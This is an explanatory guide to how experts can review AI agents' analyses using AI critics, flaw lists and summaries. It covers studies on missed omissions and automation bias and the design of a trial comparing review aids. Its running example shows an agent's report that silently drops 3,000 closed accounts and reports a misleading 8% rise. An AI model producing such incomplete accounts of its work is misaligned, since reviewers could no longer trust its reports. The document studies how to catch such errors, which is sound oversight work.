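Before checking a serious flag, an expert can write down what they will do if it is correct, such as "If these customers closed their accounts, I will not approve the 8%." If the expert then confirms the flag, they have to reject the report or explain why they changed their mind. None of these studies tested this precaution.

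### Recording why a flag was dismissed

A reviewer who dismisses a flag should give a reason that someone else can check. The scientist who rejected the criticism of the air-pollution paper cited lines 489–496 and the equation for the correction, so a colleague could confirm the decision in a minute. If the scientist had written only "not a problem," the colleague would have had to check the flag from scratch.

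For the retention run, the record might look like this:

| Flag | Decision | Reason | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 212 | Confirmed | The database guide states that closing an account empties the field. All 3,000 accounts are closed. | Reject the report, because the 8% rise is really a 4% fall |
| Step 118 | Dismissed as wrong | Step 97 merged the duplicate accounts, and the join uses the merged table. | None |
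| Step 290 | Dismissed as harmless | The script calculates the same total twice. | None for the email decision |
| Steps 31 and 365 | Dismissed as harmless | A misspelling and an unlabelled axis. | None |
| Step 400 | Open | The shop has not yet explained how it chose the two groups. | Could make any comparison of the groups unreliable |

Keeping "wrong" and "harmless" separate is useful because an engineer who later reuses the script should recheck step 290 but can leave step 118 alone.

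The expert should also state which part of the flag the reason addresses. To dismiss the flag on step 212 because of the note at step 215, an expert would have to write "no empty fields remain". Seeing this next to a flag about 3,000 deleted customers, the expert would probably notice that the reason doesn't explain who those customers were.

Over many runs, these records can also improve the critic. If experts keep dismissing flags about deleted staff accounts because the shop always excludes its own employees, someone can add that rule to the critic's instructions. Whoever adds it should first check that the rule is sound, since the critic will then stop raising such flags.

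## Finding mistakes the flaw list leaves out

Suppose the critic returns no flags for the retention run, or the expert checks every flag and none holds up. How reassuring that is depends on how often the critic catches decisive mistakes. If a share p of runs contain one and the critic catches it with probability r, then p × r of all runs end with a confirmed mistake. Among the rest, the share that still contain one is

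p × (1 - r) / (1 - p × r)

This assumes that the expert dismisses every false alarm and never dismisses a correct flag.

| Share of decisive mistakes the critic catches | Remaining risk if one run in ten has a mistake | Remaining risk if one run in two has a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 38% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 29% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9% |

A critic's catch rate also varies with the kind of mistake. If a critic catches 90% of wrong numbers but only 10% of missing caveats, an empty list is good evidence that the numbers are right and almost no evidence that the caveats are complete.

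### Why critics overlook omissions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked AI models to review answer keys meant to list every word with a given meaning. They left some keys intact, added two wrong words to others and deleted two correct words from the rest. The models had to identify which words to remove and which to add.

| Model | Planted wrong words caught | Deleted words restored | Unneeded words added per intact key |
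|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more of the deleted words, but it also suggested about five times as many unneeded ones. Some of those suggestions may have been right, because the answer keys came from a lexical database that lacks some real synonyms.

The researchers argue that this happens because a reviewer can question only the words it can think of. It can check whether a word on the page fits, but to notice a missing word it first has to think of that word, which is the same task as writing the key. Even a reviewer that never misjudges a word can't be sure a key is complete without going through every possible word or knowing how many words it should have.

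Review can therefore make work look better without making it more complete. Suppose 12 words belong in a key, and a draft has eight of them plus two wrong ones. Its precision is 80% and its recall 67%. Removing the two wrong words raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 67%. Similarly, an agent could correct every flagged sentence in the retention report and produce a report that is entirely true but never mentions the deleted customers.

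A stronger model and an easier task reduced the problem but did not remove it. GPT-5.1 received a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", so it could find missing entries by going through the list. It restored 64% of the deleted words but also proposed additions to 54% of the already complete keys. The difference of nine percentage points is not statistically significant. For wrong words, the difference was 30 points (94% versus 64%). This comparison is strict because any unneeded change counts as a false alarm, while only the right change counts as a catch. However, it treats missing and wrong words the same way.

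#### Do people overlook them too?

The evidence on human reviewers is mixed. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 crowd workers an AI model's reasoning about a moral situation and asked whether it contained an error. The workers noticed 39% of omissions, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations. Some of the omitted steps may have seemed too obvious to state.

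In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only about a quarter to a third of either kind. The similar rates may be because a physician knows what a message about a particular complaint should contain and can tell what is missing.

### What restored detection in clinical notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. They cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in such notes. To test AI judges, they removed one fact from each of 293 copies of accurate notes and added or altered something in another 202 copies. The judges could read the consultation transcript, much as a critic can read the full record behind an agent's report.

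The eight judge designs scored the flawed copy below the original in 79% to 94% of cases when something had been added or altered, counting ties as half. When something had been omitted, they did so in only 50% to 63% of cases, and guessing would give 50%. Telling judges to check for completeness mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not the notes were complete. One such design flagged 42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones. Combining the verdicts of eight attempts and having a program optimise the prompt did not produce a usable detector either.

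Detection improved when the researchers divided the task into steps:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second check removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A model decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. It caught 40% of the critical omissions. A single prompt that told a model to list the facts and then check them, with enough room to reason, flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. The single prompt cost about a tenth as much per note ($0.046 versus $0.45), but it returned only a score, while the longer procedure also identified the missing fact.

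The separate verdicts helped more than the list. A judge ranked the flawed note lower 57% of the time without the list, 63% with the list and one overall score, and 79% with a separate verdict on each fact. Averaging those verdicts would lose much of the gain, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. For the retention report, "Does it state how many customers the agent excluded?" is a better question than "How complete is this report, from 0 to 10?"

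Even so, both methods missed most omissions. When the deleted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, the longer procedure caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. The longer procedure was also much worse than ordinary judges at detecting added or altered content, so it can supplement a flaw list but not replace one.

The false-alarm rates did not hold for real notes from commercial products, where the longer procedure flagged 52% of notes with a verified omission but also 22% of notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. Some of the notes in that 22% may have had omissions that the audit missed. The procedure flagged 45 notes with a verified omission and named that omission in 34 of them.

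#### How much the wording matters

Wording had a much larger effect when Park and colleagues asked AI models to find errors in the same explanations the crowd workers had read.

| Prompt | Omissions detected | Sound explanations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| Description of each type of error | 79% | 20% |
| Question aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% |

The prompt aimed at omissions has the highest detection rate, but the description of error types is better at separating flawed explanations from sound ones. The description's detection rate is 59 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, while the omission prompt's is 40 points above.

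The clinical judges may have gained less from new wording because a missing step in a short argument can leave a visible gap between sentences, whereas a note that omits an allergy can read perfectly well. Fox and colleagues did find one change that helped. When they explicitly told the judges to report omissions, one judge's detection rate rose from 13% to 26%, with false alarms unchanged at 12%.

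Repeating a question helps less. When Park and colleagues asked for five separate verdicts on each explanation, the model recognised only 42% of the omissions even once.

### Whether a neutral summary helps

A neutral summary of a report can't reveal what the report leaves out. If the retention report never mentions the deletion, an accurate summary won't mention it either. The summary may also make the omission harder to notice by presenting the analysis as a complete sequence of steps.

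A summary of the full record can help if it includes quantities. "The data began with 20,000 customers and the final calculation used 17,000" is neutral, but it gives the reader a reason to ask about the other 3,000. Readers can compare the totals to check whether anyone is missing, even if the summary doesn't identify who.

The list of facts in the clinical study was also neutral, since the model that wrote it was not looking for faults. It described the source consultation rather than the note under review. This suggests that a neutral account is most useful for finding omissions when it describes what the work had to cover and the reviewer compares it with the work item by item. This is an inference, because none of these experiments gave human reviewers a neutral summary to help them find omissions.

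### Analyses that are consistent but wrong

A critic can also miss a mistake because every step follows from the one before. The retention calculation is correct for the 17,000 customers left in the cleaned table, so a critic that starts from that table could confirm the 8%.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared inspection with independent reproduction in *VADE*. Their system analyzes financial and legal documents to produce reference answers for AI agent tasks. To check an analysis, a second agent works out its own answer from the objective and the evidence, without seeing the analysis. A third agent compares the two and investigates any differences.

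An AI inspector received the original analyses and the evidence for 133 defects that reproduction had exposed. A second inspector then read the first one's report and looked again. Both used the same model as the main system and had the same budget as the agent that did the reproduction. Together they found 57% of the defects. In another 11% of cases, they raised a concern about the right item but misidentified the problem. They missed the remaining 32% entirely.

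| Kind of defect | Number | Missed entirely |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis is consistent, but the evidence also supports another reasonable answer | 28 | 16 (57%) |
| The conclusion goes beyond the evidence | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| All others, including missing evidence and wrong numbers (calculated from the totals) | 93 | 19 (20%) |

Consistent analyses were the largest named group among the 42 misses, but not a majority. Correcting 29 of the misses meant changing the main conclusion, so they were often serious.

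The experiment included only defects that reproduction had already found, so it can't show how many others an inspector would catch. Another test by the researchers gives some idea of how inspection and reproduction overlap. A model wrote 50 tasks with reference answers in a single pass, and 16 of the answers were defective. A review against the sources found 12 of these, and finding the other four required reproduction.

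Reproducing an answer can miss a mistake when both agents start from the same incomplete evidence. In one case, an agent saw only the evidence selected for the question and reproduced the answer, although the wider sources supported a better one. For the retention run, an agent given the cleaned table would also report an 8% rise, so it needs the original 20,000 records.

### Serious errors in long papers

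Critics also miss errors that are visible in the text, especially when the work is long. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models alter peer-reviewed machine-learning papers so that one key claim in each no longer held. After filtering out trivial changes, they had 713 altered papers. They then asked five models to rank the passages most likely to contain a serious error.

GPT-5 did best. Its top three passages included the planted error in 19.2% of the papers, and its top ten included it in 39.1%. For the other four models, the top ten included it in between 20% and 35% of the papers. An expert who checked only GPT-5's top ten passages would therefore have missed an error that undermined a main claim in about six papers out of ten.

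These scores are from 2025, and newer models have found larger shares of planted errors in other tests, such as Litvak's, which allowed much longer lists. The *FLAWS* scores are best read as a warning about short lists, since extending GPT-5's list from three passages to ten doubled the share of the errors that it included.

How the critic reads a paper also affects how many errors it finds. In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted several errors, including contradictions between distant sections, in each of a set of conference papers. GPT-5 found 51% of the errors when it read a paper in one pass and 62% when it examined one section at a time while keeping an overview of the whole paper. The experiment introduced section-by-section reading and the overview together, so it doesn't show how much the overview contributed.

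Exaggerated claims were among the harder errors to detect, while missing ethical disclosures were among the easier ones. The second result is consistent with the findings on omissions, because many papers in the field include such disclosures and a model can check for them. Reports have no standard place where a reader would expect to see the deleted customers mentioned.

### Flaws a critic detects but cannot name

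A critic may also recognise that work is poor without being able to explain why. The researchers behind OpenAI's 2022 critique experiment measured this by having a model write two answers to the same request. They then chose between the answers in two ways:

- The model's own judgment of which answer was less likely to have a flaw decided the choice.
- The model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the answer with the less serious flaw won.

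If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting differences that its critiques don't convey. The first method did better on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, while the critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension. As the models grew larger, the gap between the two methods on summaries stayed about the same.

Hidden knowledge of flaws may not explain the whole gap. The researchers point out that a model might recognise the style of a writer whose answers tend to be worse, and so make a good guess without having noticed any specific error.

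Later work has narrowed a related gap, between recognising right answers and listing them. In the answer-key study, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.93 when it judged words one at a time and 0.67 when it had to list all the words that fitted a rule. Step-by-step reasoning raised both scores to about 0.98. Reasoning helped less reliably when models had to write tests for computer code, which requires working out what a correct program should do. On that task, it reduced the gap from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8 but did not help GPT-5.1.

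This suggests that reasoning helps most when a model can apply a known rule to one item after another. It does not show how many flaws current critics detect but do not name.

One precaution that takes little effort is to have the critic rate how suspicious each part of the work is, separately from its flags. The expert can then check parts that have a high rating but no flag. A low rating doesn't justify skipping a part, because a critic can be confident and wrong.

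### Checks to add to the flaw list

Before reading the flags, the expert can write down what a sound piece of work would have to contain. This supplies the names that a search for omissions needs, and doing it first keeps the critic's choices from shaping the list. Like the requirements in the review packet, the items should come from the task rather than from the agent's report. For the retention run, the result might look like this:

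| What a sound analysis needs | What the expert finds |
|---|---|
| Every customer in the trial, or a reason for each exclusion | The report gives no exclusions, but the data falls from 20,000 customers to 17,000 |
| The number of closed accounts in each group | Absent |
| A definition of retention | Orders within 90 days, applied at step 301 |
| A significance test that compares customers | The test at step 330 counts orders |
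| Evidence that the shop assigned the groups at random | Absent |
| Evidence that customers received the emails | Absent |

The list leads the expert to the deletion even if the critic never flagged step 212. It also exposes the error at step 330, which was left out of the original flaw list.

An AI model can suggest further items, but its list needs checking too. When Chen and colleagues had models write tests for computer programs, many of the tests rejected correct programs, usually because the expected result in the test was wrong. Discarding every set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct largely solved this, but it eliminated most of the sets. A shop could similarly try an AI-written checklist on an old analysis known to be sound, and examine any requirement the analysis fails.

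When an item follows a clear rule, having the model write the rule as a short program is better than having it list the cases. In the answer-key study, three small models scored at least 0.98 when they wrote a program to select the matching words, compared with 0.26 to 0.48 when they listed the words. Counting the customers before and after each step of the retention run is such a rule.

The critic should then answer a separate question about each item that might be missing, such as "Does the report state how many customers closed their accounts?" A question like this has a definite answer, and the critic can quote the relevant sentence if there is one. These questions should supplement the ordinary request for errors, because the clinical procedure detected false additions poorly.

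For an important decision, someone should also recompute the central result without seeing the agent's method or answer. A second analyst or agent would receive the shop's question and the original records, and would have to decide how to treat closed accounts. If they found that retention had fallen, the expert would know something was wrong even if nobody had yet found step 212. This check takes much less time than repeating all 400 steps, and it is probably the best choice if the expert has time for only one extra check, because it tests the number the decision depends on.

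Finally, the packet's list of what the critic did not examine should separate steps the critic never opened from steps it opened but could not judge, such as the random assignment of customers. For a mistake in a step the critic never opened, r in the formula is usually close to zero, so the remaining risk is still about p, however short the flaw list is.

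## Testing which aid works on your own material

The shop could run a trial to find out whether flaw lists would help its own analysts with its own agent runs, since it can't learn this from the studies so far. The organisers would pick work whose mistakes they already know, vary only the aid the analysts get, and count how often the analysts reach the right verdict. The trial would also provide the direct comparison that published research lacks.

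### The four groups

The organisers assign each expert at random to one of four groups, which receive no aid, a neutral summary, a flaw list of the same length, or both. The main comparison is between the summary and the flaw list. The group without an aid shows how many mistakes experts find by themselves, and the group with both shows whether experts find more mistakes with the two aids together than with either one alone.

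All experts have the full work and the same time limit. Without the full work, they could not check a flag or find a mistake that the aid leaves out. Time spent reading an aid counts against the limit, which matters most for the group with both aids. The limit should be close to what experts have in practice, since an expert with a free week may not need an aid.

The same model should write both aids from the same record, because otherwise the trial might only show that one model is better than the other. The aids should also be the same length, so that neither group gets more information and the summary has a fair chance. A 60-word summary that mentions "cleaned" data would probably do worse than a full page of flags, but a one-page summary would have room to mention the 3,000 deleted customers.

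Having each expert try every aid in turn would take fewer experts, but someone who has read several flaw lists learns what to look for and takes that knowledge into the reviews without one. Showing the aid after an unaided attempt makes it hard to separate the aid's effect from the effect of a second look. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then revised their answers after seeing an AI's answer and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but no group took a second look without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

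Experts may try to avoid working without an aid. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it repeated a trial of AI coding tools. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks in the no-AI condition. METR considers the resulting estimate unreliable. If organisers choose the work themselves, experts cannot hold tasks back. Good pay and a short trial, which METR also suggests, may reduce the number of unaided tasks left unfinished.

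### Choosing the work

Planted errors make scoring possible. For each flawed run, the organisers should keep a clean copy and rerun every step after the planted error. If someone inserted the deletion at step 212 without rerunning the later steps, their outputs would still show 20,000 customers and reveal the error.

The errors should vary in subtlety. Zubeldia and colleagues graded theirs from subtle to blatant, and nearly every AI reviewer they tested caught more of the blatant ones. If experts catch most of the planted errors unaided, no aid can look useful. Some errors should also be omissions. In Litvak's test, the seven planted errors that every AI system missed were all omissions.

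Natural errors help check whether the planted ones are realistic, so the shop could include old reports that it later had to withdraw, as long as the experts don't remember them. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, used both natural and planted errors. People confirmed 263 of an AI checker's 316 flags on unaltered papers, a precision of 83%. Nobody knew the total number of mistakes in those papers, so the researchers planted 90 errors to measure recall, which was 60%.

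About half of the runs should be sound, and someone should have recalculated their results independently to make sure. If every run were flawed, an expert could get a perfect score by rejecting them all.

If half the work in the trial is flawed, reviewers will see far more flawed work than most of them normally do, and this affects how they judge. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The students missed 51% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of all the cells were cancerous, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Reviewers will therefore probably catch a larger share of flaws in the trial than in routine use, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the detection rates themselves.

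### Missing flags and false flags

To measure anchoring, the organisers remove the flags for some planted errors, chosen at random. They compare how often experts with the flaw list and experts without an aid catch those errors. Random removal is better than relying only on errors the critic missed, since those may be harder for people too. The share of planted errors still flagged should match the critic's usual catch rate.

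The organisers add false flags to some of the lists to measure over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* used a similar design. Forty-four physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. Every physician could consult ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether correct recommendations were better than none.

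According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. A trial of flaw lists should likewise record who opened the aid, but still count everyone in their original group, because experts who choose to open an aid may differ from those who don't.

In a trial, false flags should come with evidence that looks relevant. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians sometimes had the right answer when the AI had the wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not vary the sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, a trial whose false flags cite nothing would probably underestimate over-reliance.

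Experts also need time to start trusting the list. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. If your test includes false flags from the first review, experts may become more suspicious of the list than they would be at work.

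### What to measure

The trial needs four main outcomes:

- Decisive mistakes caught is the share of flawed runs that experts reject while naming the planted mistake. Rejecting a run for the wrong reason does not count.
- Sound work wrongly rejected is the share of sound runs that experts reject.
- Expert minutes per correct verdict is a group's total review time divided by its number of correct verdicts.
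- Confidence when wrong is the average confidence that experts state in their wrong verdicts. It matters because nobody is likely to recheck a verdict that the expert was sure about.

A test should count only the flaws that the expert marks. *CARE* (2026) tested a tool that flags omissions in medical summaries. Its main outcome counted an omission as covered if either the clinician or the tool had marked it, and coverage rose from 50% to 79%. The tool would raise coverage on this measure even if the clinicians ignored every flag, though all three clinicians also marked more omissions themselves.

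In the invented results below, each group reviewed 100 flawed and 100 sound runs. The flaw lists included the decisive mistake for 60 of the 100 flawed runs.

| | No aid | Neutral summary | Flaw list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Decisive mistakes caught, out of 100 | 30 | 34 | 42 | 45 |
| Caught among the 60 on the flaw list | 18 | 20 | 36 | 37 |
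| Caught among the 40 left off it | 12 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Sound runs wrongly rejected, out of 100 | 10 | 10 | 24 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 200 | 120 | 124 | 118 | 130 |
| Average minutes per review | 50 | 48 | 55 | 56 |
| Minutes per correct verdict | 83 | 77 | 93 | 86 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 60% | 66% | 74% | 68% |

Experts with the flaw list reported twice as many issues as experts with the summary but reached slightly fewer correct verdicts. They caught eight more decisive mistakes but wrongly rejected 14 more sound runs. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats missed weaknesses and unsupported criticisms as separate risks, because a longer review can reduce one and increase the other. The table also shows anchoring, since experts with the list caught six of the 40 mistakes that the lists left out, while unaided experts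 caught 12.

The total number of correct verdicts is a poor guide to which aid to use routinely, because flawed runs are rarer in routine work than in the test. If 10 of 100 runs were flawed, experts would catch 4.2 decisive mistakes with the flaw list and 3.4 with the summary. With the flaw list, they would also reject 21.6 sound runs instead of 9 and spend 700 more minutes reviewing. If each wrong rejection wastes 300 minutes, the flaw list would take an extra 12.6 × 300 + 700 = 4,480 minutes to catch 0.8 more mistakes, or 5,600 minutes per additional mistake.

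*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this kind of threshold the break-even defect cost. The flaw list is worth using only if the shop loses more than 5,600 minutes to a missed mistake. The weekly emails in the earlier example, at 6,000 minutes, would just qualify.

Minutes per correct verdict should be the group's total minutes divided by its total correct verdicts. An average of each expert's ratio would be undefined if any expert had no correct verdicts. Averages of ratios can also mislead when tasks differ in length. In Lijo's example, they make a tool look 21% slower, although it cuts total working time by 10% because it saves the most time on long tasks.

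### How many reviews the trial needs

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula that fits this design. The number of reviews per group is

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₁ - p₂)² × [1 + (n - 1)ρ]

p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates in the two groups. 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level (a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none), and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists). Each expert does n reviews, and ρ is the correlation between one expert's results. The last bracket is needed because four reviews by one expert contain less information than four by different people.

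To detect a rise from 27% to 45%, as in the 2022 experiment with critiques, the trial needs

7.85 × (0.197 + 0.248) / 0.0324 ≈ 108 reviews per group

if every review comes from a different expert. If each expert does four and ρ is 0.1, the last bracket is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, and the number rises to about 140.

| Reviews per expert | From 27% to 45% | From 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 reviews, 108 experts | 385 reviews, 385 experts |
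| 4 | 140 reviews, 35 experts | 500 reviews, 125 experts |
| 12 | 227 reviews, 19 experts | 808 reviews, 68 experts |

The table gives numbers per group, assuming ρ = 0.1. Each extra review per expert helps less than the one before. Even with unlimited reviews per expert, the first comparison would need at least 11 experts in each group.

These figures cover only the flawed runs. An expert who reviews four flawed runs and four sound ones, at an hour each, needs eight hours, so four groups of 35 experts would need 1,120. Few companies have 140 analysts, so several might have to run the trial together. They could also test only the summary and the flaw list, which would halve the hours, but then they couldn't tell whether either aid is better than none.

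The difference between two aids may be smaller than the difference between an aid and no aid. If the summary raised detection to 40% and the flaw list to 45%, the trial would need about 1,530 reviews per group to detect the difference, before correcting for repeated reviews by the same expert. A small trial that finds no significant difference therefore hasn't shown that the aids are equally good. Its report should give the range of differences compatible with its results.

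Organisers won't know p₁ or ρ in advance. A pilot with unaided experts can give a rough estimate of p₁. Rutterford and colleagues suggest estimating ρ from similar studies, or starting the trial and adjusting its size after the first results. The formula is less accurate when there are few experts per group. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends simulating the trial or adding clusters, which here means experts.

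### A significant result that disappeared

The formula corrects for repeated reviews by the same expert, but reviews of the same run are related too. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Kwon ran each AI code reviewer three times on each of eight files with planted defects, for 24 results per reviewer. A reviewer that looked at each file twice found the defect 22 times out of 24, and one that looked once found it 14 times. A standard test that treats the 24 results as independent gives p = 0.017, which most journals would accept as significant.

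But in 21 of the 32 combinations of file and reviewer, either all three runs found the defect or all three missed it. Kwon therefore repeated the analysis with the file as the unit.

The two reviewers differed on only five files, and the one that looked twice did better on all five. If they were equally good, each difference would be like a coin toss. Five tosses all land on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. The p-value for a second result, 18 detections against nine, rose from 0.019 to 0.109.

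Kwon had also made four comparisons, each of which could have produced a significant result by chance. Correcting for this alone raised the smallest p-value from 0.017 to 0.068, and making both corrections raised it to 0.25. A trial with four groups allows six comparisons between pairs, so its organisers should name the main one before they see any results.

Luck also accounted for much of the difference. Two of Kwon's reviewers received identical instructions for their first look, yet one found 15 defects and the other found 20. On their second look, they found only three and two more, respectively, all in the same file.

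Kwon concludes that the study was too small to detect a moderate effect, and leaves open whether a second look helps. Kwon estimates that a new study would need 12 to 25 files, depending on how consistently one reviewer does better. The shop could learn little about a fifth run from a trial with 140 reviews of only four flawed runs. With 20 flawed runs, each would get seven reviews per group. Every run should appear equally often in each group, and the analysis should allow for differences between runs as well as between experts. Zubeldia and colleagues similarly calculated the uncertainty for their AI reviewers by repeatedly resampling whole papers, which keeps the errors in a paper together.

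Unfinished reviews can also distort the result. One tool in Kwon's study produced no output in seven of its 24 runs. It found nine defects, a rate of 38% across all runs but 53% across the runs with output. An expert who runs out of time has not caught the mistake, so the review should stay in the total. Leaving it out would favour an aid that overwhelms its readers.

The people who score the reviews should not know which group each one came from. If a model does the scoring, the organisers should test it first. Kwon altered 12 true claims about the code to make them false and mixed them with 12 unaltered ones. The scoring model rejected all the false claims and accepted 11 of the true ones. Kwon had to discard an earlier version of this test because its labels revealed the answers.

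### Repeating the trial

A new critic does not always require a new trial with experts. If the critic flags a share r of the decisive mistakes, and experts catch a share a of the flagged ones and b of the others, they catch

r × a + (1 - r) × b

of the mistakes overall. In the invented results, a is 60%, b is 15% and r is 60%, so experts catch 42%. A critic that flagged 90% would raise this to about 56%. One that flagged fewer than 42% would leave experts catching fewer mistakes than they do with the summary.

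The shop can estimate the new r without experts by running the critic on the planted errors. It should use many runs and repeat the test, since Kwon's results varied so much with identical instructions. The forecast assumes that a and b stay the same, but they may change as experts come to trust the critic. The shop should therefore repeat the full trial when a forecast would change its choice of aid, when the agents start doing a different kind of work, or when the analysts have used the lists for several months. Each repeat needs new planted errors.

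### What to watch in routine use

Between trials, the shop can add an occasional planted error to the normal queue, as airports do when they add fake weapons to X-ray images of baggage. This measures how well reviewers catch errors and may also help them catch more. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter that appeared in only 10% of displays. They found it more often when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained the letter and pointed it out afterwards.

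The benefit was greatest for letters that matched the most frequent planted ones. A shop that planted only deleted customers might train its analysts to find deletions and little else. The planted errors also have to look natural. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of the fake weapons look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. The shop should reveal each planted error as soon as the analyst gives a verdict, so that nobody acts on a false report.

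Too many planted errors can make reviewers overly suspicious. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, online workers classified blood cells and received feedback on some of them. When the share of cancerous cells in the feedback set rose from 20% to 50%, the workers missed fewer cancerous cells among the rest but raised more false alarms. The shop should therefore track how often reviewers reject correct work as well as how often they miss mistakes.

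Faster reviews may also be less thorough. Lijo had an AI model check reports with nine figures each. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the model checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the reports, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may react differently from an AI reviewer. But if review times fall after the shop introduces a new critic, it should check whether its analysts are finding mistakes faster or checking less.

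Recalculating the results of some approved runs is the only direct way to find out what reviewers miss. By a rule of thumb that Lijo uses, the shop would need to audit about 300 randomly chosen approved runs this way and find no decisive mistakes before it could claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of approved runs contain one. It could also audit extra runs that had an empty flaw list, since an analyst who trusts the critic probably searched those the least.
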